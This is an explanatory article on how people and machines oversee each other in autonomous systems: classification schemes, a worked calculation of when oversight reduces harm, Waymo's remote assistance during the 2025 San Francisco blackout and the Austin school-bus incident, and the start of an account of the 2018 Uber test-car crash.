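# Human control, machine monitoring and hybrid designs in autonomous systems

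## The three patterns and how to tell them apart

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person commanding every step. Driverless taxis, aircraft autopilots, insulin pumps and software agents all fit that description, and hardly any of them works alone. People set the goals, answer the machine's questions, or watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The machine can also monitor the person, as when a car brakes because its driver has not. Engineers call nearly all of these arrangements "human-in-the-loop", a term too broad to show who can correct whom.

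A more useful classification, from control engineering, has three patterns. In human control, people direct the system by operating it, setting its goals, answering its queries, or supervising it with the power to intervene. In machine monitoring, the system observes people or the results of their actions, and it warns, corrects or takes over when its measurements indicate a need. A hybrid system monitors people and acts on its own, but it also takes commands or corrections from them. The overseer is whichever party watches the other and can intervene, so it may be a person or a machine.

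### Control loops

A control loop is a cycle of measuring a state, comparing it with a goal and acting to close the gap. With a household thermostat, someone sets the goal, called the set point, to 20 °C. When a sensor measures the room at 18 °C, the controller switches the heating on. The sensor keeps measuring, and the controller switches the heating off once the room reaches 20 °C. *Let Me Take Over*, a 2021 paper on machines whose degree of autonomy can change during use, suggests that the "loop" in "human in the loop" may come from this cycle. It adds that the word has since come to cover a system's whole life, from development to deployment.

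The thermostat's loop is closed because each measurement reflects the result of the previous action. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs from six to seven every morning no matter how warm the room is. Writers on human-machine interaction use the terms a little differently. They call a system open-loop if it only reports its measurements of a person, even if it measures continuously, and closed-loop if it also acts on them by itself. In both usages, an open loop has no automatic path from measurement back to action.

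In supervisory control, a person directs an automatic process without operating the machinery directly, as when someone sets a furnace's temperature with a dial. The supervisor can adjust the process while it runs, usually by moving a set point, or give the machine one command at a time and wait for it to report back before giving the next. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a critique of loose talk about human oversight, trace the distinction between supervisory control and direct remote operation to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors. Their diagram, possibly one of the earliest to show a supervisory control loop, adds a human operator to an automatic circuit of sensors and actuators.

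Automation is the more general word. The textbook chapter *Automation* defines it as a device or system that does all or part of a job that a human operator once did or conceivably could do. This covers thermostats, timers and driverless taxis, whoever is in charge of them.

### The classification of 2013 and its restatement in 2018

*Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control* (Munir, Stankovic and colleagues, 2013) sets out the three patterns for cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical things. Control theory has well-developed mathematics for furnaces and motors but much less for the people who use them. The paper names three challenges in closing that gap. One is understanding the complete range of human-in-the-loop controls, which the paper addresses by classifying them into the three patterns.

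Their example of human control is a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The user gives a command, such as fetching an object, and the arm works out and performs the movements. For machine monitoring, they give two examples. A sleep tracker measures a sleeper and reports on the night (an open loop), while a smart thermostat detects whether the residents are out or asleep and changes the heating accordingly (a closed loop). A thermostat with a dial may use the same furnace and the same cycle of measuring and heating as the smart one, but its resident directs the system instead of being one of the things it measures.

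Driver assistance and building energy control, which Munir and colleagues also discuss, show why a third category is needed. In both, the system takes commands from people and also monitors them, often within the same minute. A driver steers while the car tracks how well the steering is going and may correct it. An office building can cut the heating in rooms that its sensors find empty while accepting requests from people in the occupied ones.

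Five years later, Vempaty, Kailkhura and Varshney (2018), in *Human-Machine Inference Networks for Smart Decision Making*, gave the same three categories for autonomous systems. Their paper is about networks in which people pool opinions, machines pool measurements, and the two groups reach conclusions together. In their version, humans directly control the autonomous system, "the autonomous system monitors humans and takes actions if required", or both happen at once. The same section mentions fly-by-wire aircraft (where computers sit between the pilot's controls and the wings), cars with driver assistance, and medical devices used by doctors, nurses or patients, but doesn't assign any of them to a category. They don't cite the 2013 paper, so either they arrived at the scheme independently or it was already common in the field.

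The restatement is narrower in one respect, because "takes actions if required" implies a system that intervenes. A sleep tracker that prints a chart in the morning fits that wording poorly. The narrower reading is usually the one that matters for safety, since a device that only reports can do harm or good only through the person who reads the report.

A 2015 survey by Nunes and colleagues, published in an IEEE journal between the two papers, reviewed the classifications then in use and added another based on the person's role in the loop: a source of data, someone whose state the system infers, or someone who acts. Within an hour, the same factory worker can supply data through a heart-rate strap, have software infer from that data that he is tired, and serve as the actuator by closing a valve. A 2018 book by Nunes and co-authors, *A Practical Introduction to Human-in-the-Loop Cyber-Physical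 Systems*, therefore uses separate diagrams for human control and human roles.

*Empowering cyberphysical systems of systems with intelligence* (Nousias, Piperigkos and colleagues, 2021), a review of connected vehicles and factories, describes the three patterns in nearly their 2013 form. Its examples of human control include an operator who changes an assembly line's settings for a new product and an expert who takes over a robot arm remotely to make a repair. Its hybrid is a system that monitors a worker beside a robot and offers instructions, while the worker chooses how detailed they should be.

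Both versions of the paper illustrate closed-loop monitoring with a car that detects dangerous drowsiness in its driver. In the 2021 text, the car takes full control and also informs the driver. In the 2024 journal version, *Distributed intelligence in industrial and automotive cyber–physical systems*, the car takes control *or* informs the driver. The classification therefore groups cars that take control with cars that only inform the driver, although the two are very different for the person inside.

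Samad's 2023 chapter *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, which ranges from aerospace to the process industries, uses four templates instead of the three patterns: the human in the plant (the process being controlled), the human in the controller, a symbiosis of human and machine control, and humans in loops with many agents.

None of the texts that use the three patterns requires the person in "human control" to do much. A technician who watches a line run by itself for eight hours and changes one setting is exercising human control, and so is someone who moves a robot arm joint by joint. The category depends on who directs the system, not on who does the work. Likewise, in machine monitoring, a person may do all the work and the machine may act once a year. *Classification of cyber-physical production systems applications* (2018) instead sorts factory systems by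 who makes most of the decisions. It puts systems that decide everything under a human supervisor in a separate class from systems that guide a worker and systems that a worker guides. Anyone who hears that a machine is "under human control" therefore needs to know which scheme the speaker is using, because under the 2013 scheme the phrase can describe a machine that does practically everything.

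The founding papers also do not compare how safe the patterns are, but instead name research problems. Munir and colleagues wanted methods for deriving models of human behaviour, perhaps by extending system identification (estimating a mathematical model from recorded inputs and outputs), and a way to build such models into the formal theory of feedback control. Vempaty and colleagues asked for statistical models of human decisions that would allow for stress, anxiety and fatigue, and for rules that combine human and machine judgments when some contributors are unreliable. For semi-autonomous driving, they also called for new safety measures that would take into account how people respond to sudden hazards, but they did not supply any. The gap remained in 2026, when *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey of factory systems that sense and adapt to workers, concluded that theory about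 humans in the loop was well ahead of field evidence. Evidence on safety has to come from particular systems in service, such as aircraft, cars, clinics and insulin pumps.

### Other ways of sorting the same systems

The most familiar alternative terms place people in, on or out of the loop. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* that a system is usually said to have a human in the loop if it cannot work without the person, who often has to authorise its actions. A human on the loop watches and may intervene but need not. By extension, when people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the system runs. These terms capture whether an action waits for consent, which the three patterns leave out. Under the 2013 scheme, a drone that needs permission for each manoeuvre and a drone that flies until someone stops it are both under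 human control.

The loop terms are poorly suited to describing a machine that monitors a human, because they all describe where the human stands in relation to a machine that acts. Singh and Szajnfarber's longer list, reported by Lazaros and colleagues, addresses this by adding people "over" the loop, who set goals and limits; people "along" it, who do related work in parallel; and people "under" it, whose behaviour an AI system controls or influences. Machine monitoring overlaps with the last category.

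Wilson and colleagues make the more basic complaint that "human in the loop" mixes two meanings of "loop". Keeping a friend "in the loop" means keeping her informed, without expecting her to do anything. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to actuators. The phrase can therefore describe either an official whose signature the system needs or one who only receives a copy of the result. Wilson and colleagues propose dropping the metaphor for most decision software, where they find no return path. Dropping it seems too strict for physical machines, which do have control loops, but the ambiguity is worth watching for in any system.

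A different tradition ranks systems by how much the machine does. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it proceeds unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts and tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person. Unlike the three patterns, the scale records what happens if the person does nothing and when the person finds out about an action.

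SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the best-known descendant of this idea, the J3016 standard for driving automation. Its six levels, numbered 0 to 5, depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, who takes over when the system reaches its limits, and whether the system works everywhere or only under set conditions. At level 2 the car steers and the driver must supervise. At level 4 the car handles its own failures within its permitted area. J3016 has little room for machine monitoring because it defines the division of labour so precisely. Its levels cover only sustained driving, so a car whose only automation is an emergency brake sits at level 0, the same as a car without one, even though the brake is a machine overseer that can stop the vehicle.

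Scales of this kind also suggest that control is a fixed quantity, so that the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected that assumption in 2020 and drew separate axes for computer automation and human control. A piano has little automation and gives its player a great deal of control. An airbag is highly automated and gives people little control, because nobody could decide to inflate one in time. A music box is low on both. A digital camera is high on both because it sets focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer still chooses the picture, sees a preview and can change the settings. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for high levels of both. He also objected to the loop metaphor because it puts people at the edge of a machine's process, and preferred to speak of computers in a loop around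 people. Wilson and colleagues think this merely keeps a bad metaphor in use.

The dispute extends to whether AI should count as a teammate. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts collaboration between people and AI if people lead and keep final authority, and cites Shneiderman's worry that talk of teams may lead people to lose that authority.

Of these tools, the two axes best show that a designer can add automation without taking control away, but they don't show the direction of oversight. A car that corrects its driver and a car whose driver corrects it could occupy the same point on Shneiderman's chart. We start with the three patterns because they make that direction plain. It is the only thing they make plain, so consent, timing and the amount of work on each side have to be described separately.

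### Four questions

Wilson and colleagues end their critique by asking who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. Four questions cover much the same ground for systems that act in the physical world.

1. Who acts by default? If everyone does nothing for the next ten seconds, or the next day, either the machine carries on or it stops and waits. Approval before each action and a veto afterwards may look alike on an organisation chart, but they come apart when the supervisor is at lunch.
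2. Who watches? The overseer may observe the other party directly, as a camera observes a driver's eyes, or may see only results, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Both parties may watch at once, and sometimes neither does.
3. Who can override? An override is the power to cancel or replace the other party's action. Some overseers can only warn. Where both sides hold an override, one of them must prevail when they disagree, and the design settles which.
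4. With what delay and what information? Latency is the time between an event and the moment the other party learns of it or can act on it. An overseer with full authority and a thirty-second delay cannot prevent a collision that takes two. One who learns of an event at once may still misread it for want of context.

The drowsy driver example shows what these questions add. In both versions the driver acts by default and the car watches the driver, so the first two answers are the same. But one car can override the driver, while the other can only sound an alarm. The alarm also adds a delay, because a sleeping driver has to wake, understand the situation and find the wheel. The car's information is limited too, since a camera that measures eyelids cannot distinguish a driver who is falling asleep from one squinting into low sun. That mistake is far more serious in the car that takes over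 than in the car that beeps.

### When an overseer reduces harm

Human and machine overseers both miss problems, and both sometimes act when nothing is wrong. The second mistake is a needless intervention, which engineers call a nuisance activation or a false positive. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the two mistakes trade off.

Suppose that the party doing the work makes a dangerous error in a fraction *e* of operations, and that without an overseer every such error does harm. An overseer catches a share *d* of the errors in time. The overseer also intervenes needlessly in a fraction *f* of operations, and each needless intervention has a chance *h* of doing harm itself, as when a car brakes for a shadow and the vehicle behind runs into it. The harm that remains is then

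*e*(1 − *d*) + *fh*

The first term is the harm from errors that get through, and the second is the harm the overseer causes. Without oversight the harm would be *e*, so oversight helps only if *ed* is greater than *fh*, meaning that it prevents more harm than it causes.

Suppose dangerous errors occur in 1 in 10,000 operations (*e*), the overseer catches 90% of them (*d*), it intervenes needlessly in 1 in 1,000 operations (*f*), and 1% of needless interventions do harm (*h*). In a million operations, the overseer catches 90 of the 100 dangerous errors and misses 10. It also intervenes needlessly 1,000 times and does harm in 10 of them. Missed errors and harmful interventions total 20, compared with 100 dangerous errors without an overseer. If *h* were 10% instead, needless interventions would do harm 100 times and the total would be 110, so the system would be safer without an overseer.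 The break-even point is an *h* of 9%.

| Harm per million operations | From missed errors | From needless interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Overseer, *h* = 1% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Overseer, *h* = 10% | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Errors ten times rarer, no overseer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Errors ten times rarer, overseer with *h* = 1% | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Even the good overseer in this example is usually wrong to step in, with 1,000 needless interventions and 90 useful ones. This happens because dangerous errors are rare, so the ratio is a poor measure of the overseer's competence. The harmlessness of an intervention can therefore matter more than its accuracy. Many false alarms are acceptable from an overseer that can only slow a vehicle gently, but not from one that can seize the controls near the ground.

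The last two rows of the table are less intuitive. If the underlying work becomes ten times safer and the overseer stays the same, oversight that used to cut harm fivefold now slightly increases it, because there are fewer errors to catch but just as many needless interventions. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on decisions. In their survey of more than a hundred studies, which Wilson and colleagues discuss, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was stronger and improved it where the AI was not. Those studies measured the quality of decisions, not injuries, so the parallel is only suggestive.

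The formula treats all harms as equal, although a needless stop may cause a bruise while a missed error causes a death. Multiplying *fh* by the relative severity corrects for this. Latency affects the result only through *d*, because an error noticed too late counts as missed.

The most serious simplification is treating *e* as fixed when an overseer is added, because the overseer's presence may raise it. A driver who trusts the emergency brake may look at the road less, and a pilot who rarely flies by hand may fly worse when they have to. Human supervisors have a related weakness, automation complacency, in which they check a machine less because it usually works. This lowers *d*. Lazaros and colleagues list complacency, lost skill and excessive alerts among the known ways badly designed automation degrades human performance. Suppose that in the favourable case above, with *h* at 1%, adding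 an overseer doubles the error rate and the overseer catches only half of the errors. Then 100 errors per million get through, needless interventions add 10 harms, and the total is 110 again. The error rate therefore has to be measured with the two parties working together, since a rate measured before the overseer was added would miss this increase.

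## Driverless taxis that ask people for help: Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When the software's reading of a scene is uncertain, it can send a question to a person in an office in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. Waymo calls this remote assistance. It is the ask-and-answer form of human control, since the person directs the car by answering questions and doesn't follow it between them.

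During a blackout in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested help at once that the remote staff couldn't keep up. In January 2026, a remote assistant gave one car the wrong answer about a school bus.

### One request from start to finish

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the procedure in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The software keeps driving the car while it waits, and may carry on, slow down or stop.

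The request goes to a pool of agents, and a matching system assigns it to one with the right certificate for the task. Tasks range from trivial ones, such as checking whether a car is clean or empty, to harder ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. McNamara says agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average.

The car then uses the answer, delays acting on it or rejects it. McNamara's example is a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. He wrote that in the vast majority of cases, the car resolves its own question before anyone answers. After an exchange, the agent returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over by itself.

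A separate team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Its members also have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. The tool prompts the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

Because agents do not watch the cars, they can help only with problems that the software detects. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, the car does not request help. In the earlier formula, this limits *d*, the share of dangerous errors that an overseer catches in time, however good the agents are.

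*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026), published on the same day as the letter, gives figures for the whole operation. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The 70 include the emergency team, so fewer were free for ordinary questions. Median one-way latency was about 150 milliseconds from the US centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. The fleet has since grown. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported in November that 2,895 cars made up nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, which implies a total of about 3,900. The latest figure for agents is from February.

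### Whether an answer is advice

Waymo argues that its agents give "advice" because the software does the driving. Agents don't steer, brake or accelerate, and the software can reject their suggestions. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, visited one of its centres and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance, which excludes remote driving.

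*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, reaches a different conclusion. It accepts that agents generally don't work the controls, but argues that they still have significant power over the cars because their answers can determine what a car does next.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they are about different decisions. The software decides how to move, and it can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, as it did with the cyclist. It is much less able to check the answer to a factual question. If it could reliably tell whether a bus had its signals on, it would have little reason to ask, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Its power to reject advice therefore protects people less when an agent misidentifies something than when an agent suggests driving into something.

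Knowing what share of remote assistants' answers change what the car does would do much to settle the matter. Markey asked for this figure, but no company supplied it.

### The inquiry into seven companies

On 3 February 2026, Markey wrote to Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His 14 questions covered how often people intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have and how long messages take. The companies replied in February and March, and his staff followed up.

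All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests isn't material to judging its software. May Mobility argued that the companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. Both replies have some merit, because a car that requests help often may be safer than one that never does. But the number of requests also determines how many staff a company needs, and the blackout had already shown what happens when a company misjudges its staffing needs.

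Motional came closest to answering, but it described only the mix of requests. About 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% by 2026. The company credits the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional also said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss. Waymo treated its answer to that question as confidential.

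| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Where agents work | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Not reported | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Not reported | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported | United States | No |
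| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Texas, California | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |

Waymo was the only company with remote assistance agents overseas, where about half of its agents worked. It was also the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driving licence. Its agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences. Waymo replied that it trains them in local US road rules, recertifies them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to its US team.

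Markey's staff emphasize that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one, and they cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote *driving* dangerous. They also acknowledge that no research or federal standard sets a dangerous level for remote *assistance*. A remote driver must react to whatever appears in the road, while Waymo's software does its own braking and swerving. Using an agent in the Philippines adds about a fifth of a second to an exchange that already takes several seconds, most of which the agent spends reading and replying. Delay is a more serious concern for Tesla, whose staff can take the controls, although its speed limit helps.

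Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave no latency figure and argued that Aurora's trucks must remain safe even if nobody ever replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is a better test than latency because it covers what the vehicle does while it waits. In San Francisco, many of Waymo's cars had stayed in the road while waiting.

### The San Francisco blackout

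On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars could do this unaided, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks in its early days as a precaution, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the outage. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

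SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. Press reports at the time put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so the count may include some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

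Responders trying to clear the streets reportedly faced delays of up to 53 minutes in contacting the companies, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the emergency hotline. The company paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

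Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the wireless links, the cars might have rejected everything the agents proposed, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered mattered, and a system that treats each car separately can't take that into account. Waymo's account, published soon afterwards, suggests that the queue was the problem.

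Smith also questions whether such a car belongs at level 4 of the SAE scale. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe resting place while it waits for help would qualify. One that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably level 3, because it depends on a person to get it out of trouble. On this view, the blackout exposed a problem with the cars as well as the staffing, since slow answers would have done little harm if the cars had been parked at the kerb.

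Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. It sent the fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power outages, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. It also said at the hearing that it had set up a form of triage for urgent problems and given hotline staff more training. It would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of remote staff to operating vehicles was, or when it would add capacity.

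Asking for fewer confirmations shortens queues but also removes a check. Waymo hasn't published how often the agents' confirmations had prevented a mistake, so it is unclear whether this is a good trade. The cars have continued to have trouble at intersections under manual control. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, reported a further recall in November 2026 over those intersections and closed freeway lanes, shortly after California barred the cars from its freeways.

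### How a queue gets out of hand

A staffing calculation shows how suddenly such a system can fail. It uses Waymo's February 2026 figures, a fleet of 3,000 and a staff of 70. The request rates and the 30 seconds per answer are invented, and the calculation counts only requests that an agent has to answer.

If each car asks once an hour, the fleet sends 3,000 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 25 agents busy on average. The other 45 have nothing to do, so the operation looks overstaffed.

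If each car requests help four times an hour, the fleet sends 12,000 requests and needs 100 agents. The 70 on duty can each answer 120 requests an hour, or 8,400 in total, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. A blackout in one city can cause the same overload. If 1,000 cars there each request help ten times an hour and the other 2,000 cars do so once, the total is also 12,000. If all the cities share the same agents, passengers hundreds of miles from the blackout will wait too.

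The backlog would not grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer probably won't send another question. If waiting cars send nothing new, the queue levels off at 900 cars, because the remaining 2,100, each sending four requests an hour, generate the 8,400 requests an hour that the agents can handle. Each wait lasts about six and a half minutes, and if cars stop while they wait, 30% of the fleet is stopped at any moment.

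In this example, 70 agents can keep up if cars average fewer than 2.8 requests each per hour, although requests that happen to arrive close together would cause some short waits. Above that rate, the queue keeps growing unless the company adds agents, spends less time on each request, reduces the number of requests or takes cars off the road. Koopman's advice to suspend service early is a way of taking cars off the road. It works best before the queue forms, while the cars can still drive themselves away.

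Growth makes the planning harder. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November 2026, links to earlier coverage of reported plans for a fleet of 20,000. At the invented rates, a fleet that size would occupy 167 agents in an ordinary hour and 667 in a bad one. McNamara expects requests per mile to keep falling as the software improves, but expansion works against this because new cities bring unfamiliar situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars in a rollout to 15 US cities encountering events they had no set response for.

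### Rules on staffing and location

California has responded with a law that covers peak demand for remote assistance. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the text the governor signed on 30 September 2026. From July 2028, manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in their own planning. They must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the connection. In the example above, the manufacturer would need at least 100 agents on duty, or a way to call them in immediately, even though 25 would normally be enough.

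The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analysed an earlier version of the bill in April that set a fixed ratio of remote assistants to vehicles. The final law instead specifies a required result. This suits the problem better because the right ratio depends on how often cars request help, but regulators will need data on requests and response times to enforce it. The law does require manufacturers to report the response times of technicians they send to incidents. It also introduces penalties for blocking emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

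Federal lawmakers have focused mostly on where the agents work. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to investigate the companies' practices, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported. His office announced that he would soon introduce a bill on agents' location, latency and qualifications, with reporting requirements. A few days before the inquiry began, he had introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report miles driven and unplanned stoppages. A House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve H.R. 8870, a bill on driverless trucks. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes the bill's requirement that all remote assistants work from the United States or its territories. The agent involved in the Austin mistake was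 in Michigan, so a US location requirement would not have prevented it, and neither would a faster connection.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

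*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next. It is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind the Waymo car also passed, bringing the total to six. No crash occurred.

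The car was right to request help and wait for the reply, but the wrong answer prompted it to leave a safe position. Waymo says the software can reject bad suggestions, but in this case the software could not judge the reply without the same fact it had requested. Keeping the car stationary while its sensors still detected an extended arm might have helped, but only if the software could recognise the arm.

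Markey's staff asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither a foreign licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work overseas, and its US centres have lower latency. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer. Its investigation was still open when it released its account on 3 March 2026, and it intended to determine a probable cause and issue recommendations.

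This was one of a series of incidents, not all of which should be blamed on remote agents. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. NHTSA had opened an evaluation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that it said it had finished installing in mid-November. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, the defect could make a car pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. The software could therefore cause much the same behaviour without a wrong answer from an agent. The NTSB describes an agent's mistake only in the 12 January incident.

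In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to review whether the update was an adequate remedy. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, and NHTSA will look for their causes. The query is not a finding against the company. St-Pierre reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

### The crash record

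Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these episodes might suggest. According to McNamara's letter, Waymo's cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas over the first 127 million driverless miles. McNamara adds that Waymo publishes Safety Impact Reports and doesn't ask NHTSA to keep the narratives in its collision reports confidential.

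The 90% figure comes from the company, but it appropriately measures the cars and their remote staff working together. It therefore can't show how much the staff contribute. Their correct answers may have prevented some crashes, or nearly all the benefit may come from software that doesn't get tired or drunk.

Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm in the two failures. Nobody collided with anything on East Oltorf Street, and an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late because a robotaxi blocked it doesn't count as a crash. Human drivers did worse than the car at the school bus, since three had already gone past before it sent its question. In a blackout, though, human drivers make their mistakes separately at dark intersections, and most get through. Waymo's cars share the same software and pool of agents, so hundreds of them can stop for the same reason on the same evening.

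## A person supervising a self-driving test car: the 2018 Uber crash

Waymo's remote agents respond to a car's queries but don't watch it between them. A person can instead watch a machine continuously, ready to step in, while it drives without sending queries. Companies that test self-driving cars use this arrangement when they put an employee in the driver's seat. Safety then depends on the employee noticing trouble, because the car may not report it.

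On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency.

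### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk.

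| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification and response | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
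| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 41 | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
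| 0.02 | 39 | Operator's steering disengages the system | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Disengaged | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, and without that record it couldn't determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, so it didn't predict that she would be in the car's path until the last moments. The car slowed slightly before the impact, but only because of a planned right turn.

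Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators met such pedestrians routinely, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare for them. But the software was not programmed to allow for such crossings by default. It could predict one only if it classified someone continuously as a pedestrian and tracked their movement.

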